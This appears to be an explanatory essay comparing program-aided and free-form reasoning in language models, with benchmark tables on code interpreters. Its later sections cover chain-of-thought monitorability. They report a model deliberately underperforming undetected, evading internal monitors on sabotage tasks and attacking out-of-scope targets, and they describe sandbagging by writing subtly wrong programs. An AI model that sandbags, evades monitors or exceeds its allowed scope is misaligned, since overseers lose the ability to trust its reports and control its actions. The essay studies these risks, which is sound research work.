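The table compares the instruct models that had CodeAdapt with their reasoning counterparts. Countdown asks the model to combine the numbers 1 to 10, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Zebra consists of logic-grid puzzles, and AIME is again competition math. Each cell gives the instruct model with code, then the reasoning model, then the difference:

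| Pair | All eight tasks | Countdown | AIME | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 67.2 / 54.7 (+12.5) | 71.6 / 84.2 (−12.6) | 40.0 / 70.6 (−30.6) | 78.2 / 86.6 (−8.4) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking | 63.9 / 53.0 (+10.9) | 98.9 / 87.4 (+11.5) | 43.5 / 65.9 (−22.4) | 65.8 / 45.8 (+20.0) |
| Qwen 3 30B, Instruct and Thinking | 59.6 / 63.8 (−4.2) | 87.4 / 94.7 (−7.3) | 74.1 / 75.3 (−1.2) | 73.9 / 78.2 (−4.3) |
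| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and QwQ 32B | 53.4 / 48.9 (+4.5) | 100.0 / 60.0 (+40.0) | 37.6 / 75.3 (−37.7) | 72.9 / 80.8 (−7.9) |

Three of the four instruct models with code scored higher on average than their reasoning partners, but the results differed by type of task. V3 with code beat R1 on all five instruction-following and language tasks but lost on all three formal tasks, where one would expect an interpreter to help most. On AIME, every reasoning model beat its partner, though Qwen 3's lead was tiny. Competition problems depend on finding the right idea, and Gemini did only about 20% of its AIME reasoning in code, compared with about 80% for the logic grids.

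The overall scores also give more weight to tasks with more problems, and two instruction-following benchmarks contain over half of the 918 problems. If each task counts equally, V3's lead over R1 shrinks from 12.5 points to 8.0, but the order within each of the four pairs stays the same. The paper weights tasks by number of problems for the individual models in its main table and weights them equally in a later table, so V3 with CodeAdapt scores 67.2 in the main table and 70.1 in the later one.

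Code contributed little without good examples. With every task weighted equally, the ingredients combine like this:

| Condition | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no examples | 44.7 | 47.6 |
| Text, with examples | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| Code, no examples | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| Code, with examples | 70.1 | 68.0 |

Over all four models, code without examples raised the average only from 46.6 to 48.3. On Countdown it hurt V3, which solved 22.1% of the problems in text and 12.6% with code. Adding examples chosen only for being correct raised the code result to 14.7%, while examples that had proved useful on other problems raised it to 71.6%. V3 evidently could write a search program for Countdown but rarely did so without the useful examples. Similarly, GPT-4o could solve most Game of 24 puzzles with code only when the prompt steered it toward that approach.

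Qwen 3, the exception overall, had less to gain from CodeAdapt. Its instruct version already solved 94.7% of Countdown problems in plain text, the same as its reasoning version, but only 87.4% with CodeAdapt.

Zhang, Colas and colleagues spent less than $25 per model to find CodeAdapt's examples for all tasks, and they cite about $300,000 for training R1 on top of V3. V3 with CodeAdapt also wrote 43% fewer tokens than R1. The researchers name AIME as a task where reasoning models remain better, and they do not claim that CodeAdapt can replace those models.

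The comparison cannot show how much an interpreter adds to a reasoning model, because R1 had neither the interpreter nor the worked examples. Zhang, Colas and colleagues expect reinforcement learning and code to work well together, since training can also teach a model when to call tools.

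## Code as an option: models trained with an interpreter

CodeAdapt used two worked examples in the prompt to teach instruct models to use an interpreter. A model can also learn this through reinforcement learning, by running code while it works on thousands of practice problems. Code use remains optional after this training.

### One training episode

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained a model this way on mathematics. One of their examples asks for the largest four-digit number N for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. The model then has to divide N by 1,000 and add the quotient to the remainder. An episode on such a problem goes like this:

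1. The model starts to reason in text, here about remainders after division by 7.
2. It writes a short program between two tags. When it writes the closing tag, the system pauses the model and runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.
3. The system inserts the output into the text, and the model continues from there. In the example, the first program returns the remainders of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The model then writes a second program that searches through the digits, and the output gives N = 5694 and the sum 5 + 694 = 699.
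4. The model writes its final answer, 699.
5. A simple rule compares this with the known answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that well-rewarded episodes become more likely.

Before this training, the model worked on the same problem in text. It found 5624, which has the required property but is not the largest such number, and so answered 629.

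If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and can try again. In one episode, the model called a function it had not defined, wrote "Oops" and corrected the program, although its training data contained no examples of such corrections.

The reward does not depend on whether the code ran or whether the final answer matches the code's output. Feng and colleagues kept it simple to give the model fewer ways to earn it without solving the problem. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) tried subtracting half a point for code that failed to run. The penalty did not improve accuracy, and they suspect it encouraged the model to write overly simple programs. Both teams excluded the interpreter's output from the text that the model learns to produce, which made training more stable.

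### Accuracy against training in text

Feng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruct model with 32 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions in which code and its output had replaced calculations by hand, and then began reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained the same model on solutions in text, followed by reinforcement learning without an interpreter:

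| Training | Interpreter | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 26.7% | No score |
| Worked solutions with code | Yes | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Worked solutions in text, then 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning | No | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Worked solutions with code, then 400 steps of reinforcement learning | Yes | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The model trained with an interpreter was 27 points more accurate on AIME 2024 and almost 13 points more accurate on AIME 2025. By the end of training, it used code on nearly 98% of problems, and its solutions were about 40% shorter than before reinforcement learning.

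Comparing step counts overstates how much training time the interpreter saved, because the processors have to wait while the code runs. Li, Zou and Liu measured 118 seconds per training step without an interpreter, 237 with one call allowed per solution and 288 with two. At those ratios, 400 steps with an interpreter would take as long as 800 to 980 steps without one.

Li, Zou and Liu skipped the worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points (about four of the 30 problems) more than the same training produced without an interpreter. The paper also reports an average of 62.1% over five benchmarks, but the five scores in its table average 56.1%. With the corrected average, the model's lead over the best earlier tool-using model falls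 from 14.7 points to 8.7.

The gain from an interpreter looks much smaller for models that already reason at length. Feng and colleagues also applied ReTool to R1-Distill-32B, which then scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores, 72.9% and 59.0%, for the same model without ReTool or an interpreter. Differences in test settings may explain part of the gap, but these results show no sign of a gain from ReTool.

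Li, Tang and colleagues had more success with their own method, CoRT, which fine-tunes a distilled model on long solutions that include code. It raised R1-Distill-32B's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 77.5% to 81.8%. Combined with reinforcement learning, CoRT raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 48.1% to 58.3%. However, DeepScaleR, a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning in text alone, scored 56.3%. Reinforcement learning may therefore account for most of the small model's ten-point gain, and the interpreter for only about two points.

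### Solutions too long to write out

Besides preventing slips, an interpreter may let a model reach some solutions that it would have practically no chance of producing with text alone. Lin and Xu (2025) argue this in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* and support it with two theorems.

The first theorem imagines a problem whose solution requires a value from a random oracle. This is an idealized black box that returns an unpredictable string of m bits for each input, and always the same string for the same input. A model with access to the oracle can look up the string, while a model without it has to guess. If the two models are otherwise identical, then

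> probability that the text model writes the solution = probability that the tool model writes it × 2⁻ᵐ

When m is large, the text model's chance of success is negligible. This result depends mostly on the random-oracle assumption, because no model can predict by reasoning what a random oracle will return. But a model can in principle trace an ordinary program step by step.

The second theorem covers ordinary programs and is more relevant to the program advantage. Under its definition, a strategy is feasible if the model has some chance of writing out a solution that uses it within a fixed token budget, which includes the prompt and any tool output. A loop that checks every number up to n takes a few dozen tokens, however large n is. In text, the model has to write something for each number, so the number of tokens grows with n. For any budget, only the program fits once n is large enough.

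Lin and Xu's example is a loop over ten million numbers, and their experiments allowed 16,384 tokens per response. If checking each number took ten tokens, a text solution would reach that limit after about 1,600 numbers.

The theorem compares strategies rather than answers, so a text model that found a formula to avoid the ten million checks would count as using a different strategy. The theorem also doesn't account for the program's running time, and some of its examples assume that the program already has its data. Solving 1,000 equations takes one line of Python if the coefficients are in memory, but if the model had to copy a million coefficients from the prompt, the program would exceed the budget too. Copying also made programs less accurate than text on GraphGym's network problems.

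Both theorems also state that a model with a tool can do everything a text model can, because it can leave the tool unused. But training may still lead it to use code on problems it would have solved in text.

To test the argument, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with an interpreter on 10,000 problems. They then compared it with a text model on AIME and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems:

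| Benchmark | Text, one attempt | Interpreter, one attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Interpreter, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, hardest 512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

In the last two columns, a problem counts as solved if at least one of the 256 attempts is right. If an interpreter only made the model more reliable on problems it already sometimes solved, the gap should nearly close with so many attempts. On AIME, it shrank to two or three problems out of 30. On Omni-MATH, it shrank only from 15.4 points to 13.7. Of the 512 Omni-MATH problems, the model with an interpreter solved 79 that the text model never solved, and failed on nine that the text model did solve.

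The comparison favors the interpreter to some extent, because the text model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, without the additional reinforcement learning that the interpreter model received. Training alone could explain part of the gap on single attempts. It is less likely to explain the gap after 256 attempts, since Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that text-only reinforcement learning does little to help a model solve new problems when it has that many tries.

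The interpreter also helped on problems that do not look computational. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how much each Omni-MATH problem depends on standard computation and how much on mathematical insight. Even in the groups of problems that depended most on insight, the model with an interpreter led the model without one by about 9 points after 256 attempts. The interpreter may help partly by letting the model test guesses. In a problem about complex numbers, the model guessed a bound of √3 from a simple case, ran several programs to look for a case below it, and then argued for the bound algebraically.

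### What effective use of code looks like

A model can use an interpreter more often without becoming more accurate. Lin and Xu trained one version of their model to start using code earlier. Its first program came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and it ran an average of 3.3 programs per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 did not measurably change.

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, looked for habits that distinguish stronger models. They gave three models an interpreter and tested them on SymBench, a set of symbolic problems in areas such as logic, search and optimization. A language model then checked the solutions for four behaviors:

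- verification, or checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or revising an approach that fails
- subgoal setting, or splitting a problem into parts
- backward chaining, or working backward from the desired result

Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, solved 66.5% of the problems, compared with 36.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also showed each behavior more often than the other two, backtracking in 44% of its solutions while they did so in less than 10%. All three models often set subgoals, so this behavior did not distinguish the stronger models from the weaker ones.

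With only three models, which differ in much more than these habits, the comparison can't show that the habits cause the better results. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they added the behaviors to the worked solutions used in ReTool's first stage. These are the average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Before training | ReTool | ReTool with added behaviors | Effect of the behaviors |
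|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.7% | 51.6% | 52.8% | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2% | 44.7% | 49.5% | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8% | 74.0% | 65.6% | −8.4 |

The added behaviors helped the two instruct models but hurt the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, which already had them. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues point out that Qwen3-8B's solutions became much shorter after fine-tuning, and that the version with added behaviors used words such as "wait" and "check" less often. The new examples may have replaced useful behaviors with poorer imitations. Consistent with this, the same examples improved results when the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not yet learned to reason at length.

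### The same models with and without Python

Developers of commercial models also offer code interpreters, so the effect can be measured by testing one model with the tool on and off. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, did this for seven models on 1,000 competition problems. The interpreter was the only tool, so web search could not contribute to the gains:

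| Model | Type | Without Python | With Python | Difference | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Instruct | 30.0% | 28.7% | −1.3 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruct | 24.6% | 27.0% | +2.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Instruct | 24.3% | 25.1% | +0.8 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | 45.4% | 45.7% | +0.3 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Reasoning | 28.0% | 40.5% | +12.5 | 17% |
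| o4-mini | Reasoning | 45.1% | 64.4% | +19.3 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 67.5% | 71.9% | +4.4 | 14% |

The average gain was 5.5 points, mostly from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The three instruct models gained almost nothing, as in CodeAdapt, where code without good examples hardly helped instruct models. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not benefit either.

GPT-5 gained much less from Python than o4-mini did, only partly because it had fewer errors to correct. Python removed 14% of GPT-5's errors, compared with 35% of o4-mini's. This could mean stronger models need the interpreter less, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and all seven models date from 2025.

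These problems also do not represent mathematics as a whole, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used a language model to select problems on which Python is helpful but can't produce the full solution alone. This left out the problems where an interpreter should help most and those where it should not help at all. None of the models is close to a perfect score, which is an advantage of the benchmark. On AIME 2024 and 2025, by contrast, Li, Tang and colleagues list scores above 95% for o3 and o4-mini with tools, which leaves little room to measure further benefit.

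### When the model overrules the interpreter

The gains show that executing code still helps some reasoning models, but they do not measure the accuracy advantage of program-aided over free-form reasoning, because the model writes the final answer itself. In the bagel problem, for example, the model could answer 9 even if its program printed 8.

Some developers deliberately give models this freedom to disregard code output. The prompt for SimpleTIR, another model trained with an interpreter, describes code results as only auxiliary and adds that "you can choose to believe or not believe it". The model can therefore reach a wrong answer despite a correct program, or a right answer despite a faulty one, as models could when they simulated their own programs, but it now has the output to guide it.

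Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied how often models reject correct output. They had a language model read more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained with an interpreter. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning conflicted with the code's output. In more than half of these conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning.

In one example, the model has to find the square of the shortest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. Its reasoning gives 18. It then runs a program that returns the correct answer, 17, but still answers 18.

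Across four models and four datasets, at least 15% of wrong answers came from solutions in which the code had returned the correct result. For a model that gets 45% of problems wrong, this would lower accuracy by about 7 points. The estimate is rough because the judging model was asked whether the output was correct, not whether the solving model had rejected it. In some of these cases, the solving model may have misread the output or copied it wrongly. Either way, the final answer does not follow from the program, so a reader cannot rely on the code to explain it.

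Xu and colleagues reduced these errors without retraining the models. Their system measures how confident a model was when it wrote a program, using the probability p of the most likely token at each of the program's n positions:

> confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the confidence is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that tells it to believe the output. Otherwise, the sentence tells it to consider improving the code or changing its approach. This raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

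Accuracy fell considerably when Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that the models trusted every output. Models evidently also reject many wrong outputs, and they lose the correct answers they reach that way if they have to accept everything. But the test is harsher than a true constrained design, because the inserted sentence leads the model to answer from the current program's output, even if it wrote that program only to calculate an intermediate step.

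A model can also waste effort by repeating the interpreter's work without changing the answer. When Li, Tang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 an interpreter, it often calculated in text first and used code only to check the result. It also often recalculated the code's output in text. They edited 30 solutions to remove these habits, adding sentences such as "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". After fine-tuning on the edited solutions, R1-Distill-32B used about 30% fewer tokens than the original model and was about as accurate.

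A reader can check some of these solutions by rerunning the code and comparing its output with the final answer. A match confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that the model got its answer from the code. Li, Zou and Liu had to count the programs their model wrote before giving an answer separately from those it wrote only to check an answer it had already given.

### Correct answers without a derivation

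Models can also rely too much on an interpreter. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe a model solving for a minimum value. Without Python, it derives the minimum step by step, but with Python, it tries many values and reports the smallest result without showing that a smaller one is impossible. The program runs without errors and the answer is correct. They call this failure "tool-induced myopia".

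To measure it, they compared solutions to problems that the models had answered correctly. GPT-5 judged which solution had fewer reasoning errors, and on average it chose the one without Python 52.4% of the time. Solutions with Python also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8% versus 46.2%). A reference solution covers only some of the valid routes to an answer, so a missing step is not always a fault.

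These averages don't show how widely the models differed. The judge preferred the solutions without Python for five of the seven models, most clearly for GPT-4.1 mini (58.6%). But for Claude Opus 4, it preferred the solutions with Python 58.6% of the time, and for o4-mini it was nearly evenly split. Accuracy improved most with an interpreter for these last two models, so better answers did not generally come with worse reasoning.

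The kinds of error changed more consistently. With Python, the models made fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra but more unjustified inferences and unsupported assumptions. The more programs a solution used, the worse it tended to do relative to its text counterpart. Models probably run more programs on harder problems, though, so this doesn't prove that running more code causes worse reasoning.

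Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions themselves and found the problem in 54% of them. They chose the solutions that the automatic measures rated worst, so the figure is a poor estimate of how common the problem is overall.

Tool-induced myopia is a different fault from overruling the interpreter. A model overrules the interpreter when it answers 18 after its code returns 17. In tool-induced myopia, the answer follows from the program, but the program does not establish that the answer is right, as when a model finds a minimum by trying values. A constrained design would prevent overruling but not myopia. It would still return the unproven minimum from the same search, and that result would be faithful by construction.

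Getting models to justify their answers can reduce the accuracy gained from the interpreter. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to the ordinary ones with Python 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% that the model scored without an interpreter. Fine-tuning worked better. They trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same results, rewarding it for preferring the one with a fuller derivation to the one that relied on the code. Accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%, and the judge preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time.

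## Will stronger models make constrained designs uncompetitive?

A constrained design can make answers easier to check and still lose out to a less constrained one that is right more often. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Programs were more accurate than free-form reasoning because models made execution errors when they worked in text.
2. Execution errors become rarer as models improve.
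3. Translation errors remain, as do tasks that people can't state formally.
4. Developers will not accept a lasting loss of accuracy.

If all four are true, constrained designs will survive only in narrow uses, such as heavy computation and machine-checked proof.

### Execution errors and the rival with an interpreter

The experiment by Tong and colleagues supports the first premise most directly, since nearly all of the program advantage they measured came from running the code. The Codex results support it less clearly, because the code format may also have improved that model's plans. But a model can plan in code without being constrained to, by drafting a program, reading it over and then answering in prose.

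Sun and colleagues showed with their tracing tests that execution errors have also become rarer, which is the second premise. A defender of programs can reply that even a low error rate per step ruins a long calculation, and that programs still had a large advantage on networks of 100 nodes.

This reply shows that models still need interpreters, but not that they need constraints. A model with optional code use can run the same program on the same interpreter, and can answer in prose when a program wouldn't suit the problem. A constrained design is more accurate only when the other model misjudges when to rely on the interpreter. For example, GPT-4o tried to multiply medium-sized numbers in text, and models trained with an interpreter sometimes rejected the interpreter's correct output. But training can probably reduce these errors, and accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues made models trust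 every output. The most serious competitor of a constrained design is therefore a model that has the same interpreter and can choose when to rely on it.

### The break-even length of a task

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how execution errors and translation errors trade off when the text model has no interpreter.

Suppose a task takes n steps. A model working in text slips on each step with probability q, independently of the other steps, and one slip makes the answer wrong. Its text plan is right with probability P. A correct program is 0.95 times as likely as a correct text plan, because the model misstates some problems when it turns them into code. The interpreter never slips. Then

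> accuracy in text = P × (1 − q)ⁿ
>
> accuracy with a program = 0.95 × P

P appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Text is more accurate as long as (1 − q)ⁿ is greater than 0.95, which means

> n < ln(0.95) / ln(1 − q)

If the model makes an error once in 100 steps (q = 0.01), text wins on tasks of up to about 5 steps. If it makes an error once in 10,000 steps (q = 0.0001), text wins on tasks of up to about 513. This illustrates the pessimistic argument that, as models improve, the interpreter becomes unnecessary for more tasks while the 5% handicap stays the same.

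The handicap matters as much as the slip rate, however. These are the break-even lengths, in steps, for other values:

| Chance of a correct program relative to a correct text plan | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 22 | 223 | 2,231 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 51 | 513 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If programs become as reliable as text plans, text is never more accurate, however rare slips become. For small handicaps, the break-even length is roughly the handicap divided by the slip rate. A handicap of 0.05 and a slip rate of 0.01 give a break-even length of about 5 steps, which stays the same if a new generation of models cuts both by a factor of ten.

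Longer tasks can also cancel the progress. Suppose people give better models longer tasks, with 10 steps at q = 0.01, 100 at q = 0.001 and 1,000 at q = 0.0001. In each case, the model carries out about 90% of its correct text plans without error, which is still below the 95% for programs. Better execution therefore favors text only if the error rate falls faster than tasks lengthen and faster than translation improves.

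Published scores give a rough idea of the handicap. Under the model's assumptions, slips can only lower the text score, so the program score divided by the text score is an upper limit on the relative reliability of programs. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, the limit is 0.994, so the handicap could be tiny. For the five open models that Bansal and colleagues tested on the logic problems in FOLIO, the limit averages 0.84. With a handicap that large and one slip per 1,000 steps, programs would be more accurate only on tasks of more than about 170 steps, far more than a FOLIO puzzle needs.

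Real models differ from the illustration in several ways. A reasoning model catches some of its own slips, so q has to be the rate of slips it misses. Some models also reach the right answer despite a bad plan. The handicap varies too. It barely changes when a Tower of Hanoi puzzle gets another disc, but it grows when a model has to copy a larger network into its program.

### Errors that an interpreter does not remove

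The third premise requires the accuracy of free-form reasoning to rise faster than that of programs. It isn't enough for some translation errors to persist, because programs improve too. Free-form accuracy did rise faster from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 on hard finance questions, and from StarCoder+ to GPT-4 on FOLIO. But two comparisons don't establish a general rule, and GPT-4 improved more with programs than with free-form reasoning on the exact procedures that Zhang, Ge and colleagues tested.

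When the same kind of task comes up repeatedly, developers can also avoid many translation errors by writing and testing one program and using the model only to supply the inputs. A payroll office, for example, could use a fixed formula for overtime and have a model read the hours from a timesheet. The model may still misread the hours, but it can't misstate the formula. This works only for tasks that someone has specified in advance. These are the "narrow uses" in the argument, and they can still be common and important, as payroll is.

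Other tasks cannot be stated formally. Whether a letter of reference is lukewarm depends on its tone, what it omits and the customs of a profession, and no known rule covers all of these. A program could count the positive adjectives exactly, but the count would not establish whether the letter is lukewarm. A stronger model could write a better rule, but it would also judge the letter better without one. Of the replies to the four premises, the reply to this half of the third is the weakest, unless the program can call a model to make the judgment.

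### Larger models and their stated reasoning in 2023

The remaining premise is about what developers will give up, which depends partly on what they get from free-form reasoning. If a model's written steps already showed how it reached its answers, few people would give up much for a guarantee that they did.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an early reason for doubt in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In separate experiments, they cut its reasoning short, added mistakes to it, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and looked at the model's answers.

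Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, the algebra set, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Putting dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the model did not seem to be using the extra length for hidden work. Rewording the reasoning barely affected accuracy either, which suggests that the model had not hidden useful information in its choice of words.

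Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by how often reasoning before answering changed the answer. On seven of the eight tasks, it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. They also tested addition problems, which gave them better control because they could vary how many numbers each problem contained and how long those numbers were. Reasoning again made less difference in larger models, and it also made less difference on easier problems.

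Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often reasoned less faithfully, and suggested choosing a less capable model where a faithful explanation matters. As with a constrained design, the user then gives up some accuracy for a faithful explanation.

An important weakness of Lanham and colleagues' measure is that an unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need its written reasoning, not that the reasoning was false. A model that can add 264 and 964 immediately will answer 1,228 whether or not it writes out the steps, and the steps may still describe its calculation correctly. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal process. The reasoning they studied in 2023 was also short, averaging four sentences, and came from models without the training that produced o1 and R1.

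### Monitoring reasoning in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly studied a more modest property, monitorability, which is whether a person or another model can detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning. Reasoning that leaves out a great deal can still contain a sentence that reveals a plan to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

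The opportunity depends on two conditions. The first is that the model must write down its steps to solve the task. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reasoning is easier to monitor on tasks that require multi-step computation. This fits the results on addition, where reasoning mattered most for hard sums and weaker models.

The other condition is that training doesn't reward reasoning for looking good. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains the idea behind the company's approach. If training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI accidentally violated this condition. OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect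 on monitorability, and the reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

In March 2026, the outlook still seemed fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models mostly couldn't change their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding the word "chromosome" while answering a genetics question. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times. A model with so little control over its reasoning would probably struggle to keep a plan out of it.

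Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the results were much worse. The test measures how often a model followed instructions to change its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Reasoning changed as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

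OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI says its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra was better aligned overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding tasks. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the model's system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that monitorability also decreased in its standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits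 "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the overall decrease "substantial". A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning.

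The third cause would be the hardest to avoid, because it follows from making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text before any further training. Models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same correlation and concludes that better prediction makes models harder to monitor. But the ability to reason silently is only an indirect measure of monitorability, since a model that has it may still write down its reasoning, and OpenAI calls its own measures imperfect.

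The same OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In March, according to The Decoder, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had reduced that control by more than a factor of ten. The type and amount of training may explain the difference, but the conflict is a good reason not to extrapolate far from either result.

Architecture can also contribute. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their intermediate results through some of the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further.

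The optimists have experimental results too. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because training had compressed it and in another because the model had learned to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. For models without such damage, the paper reports better prediction of safety-related behavior on three benchmarks.

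The reward may have a loophole. Reasoning that merely announced a decision the model had already made would also be informative about the output. It would help a monitor predict what the model will do, but not explain why. These experiments also don't show that the method works on a model as capable as Astra.

### What a program shows and what it hides

An interpreter will compute 23 − 5 × 3 as 8 however Astra's successors reason, so a program's guarantee doesn't depend on what the model reveals. That guarantee becomes relatively more valuable as written reasoning becomes less dependable.

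But the guarantee begins only once the model has written the program, and how the model chose that program stays hidden. The trends that worry people who monitor reasoning also make this stage more opaque. A model that can solve harder problems silently can settle on an answer first and then write a program that produces it. Lanham and colleagues warned in 2023 that such after-the-fact reasoning might affect methods meant to be faithful by construction.

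Suppose a bank asks a model to write a program for scoring loan applications, and the program subtracts points for certain postcodes. Anyone who reads the program can see the deduction, remove it and recalculate every score. They can't tell from the code whether the model copied a common practice, found a pattern in the data or meant to exclude a particular group. Free-form reasoning might reveal the motive, but it is uncertain evidence because it might also leave the motive out.

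Deliberate underperformance is the clearest example of the limit. A model can deliberately fail a test by writing a slightly wrong program for the interpreter to run, and nothing in the code shows whether the error was accidental. A monitor reading free-form reasoning has a chance of finding the intention there, although Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to.

Explicit code still helps when there is no reasoning to read. According to Financial Express, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at its highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no reasoning tokens. A monitor could still inspect those calls. In other simulations, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often acknowledged in its reasoning which targets were in scope and then attacked others anyway. That reasoning was useful evidence that the actions alone would not have supplied.

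A developer can use both kinds of evidence, because a reasoning model usually writes free-form reasoning before its program, and developers can still monitor that reasoning when the answer is constrained. The constraint does lower accuracy on tasks where programs do worse, and developers would have to accept that loss.

### What developers have given up so far

OpenAI's release of Astra is the closest thing to a test of whether a developer will accept a less capable model because it is easier to check. The company calls monitorable reasoning a core goal of its research, but it released a more capable model that was harder to monitor. This is only an analogy, since OpenAI was not deciding whether to constrain Astra's answers to the output of programs. But it suggests that even a company that values legible reasoning can choose capability over it.

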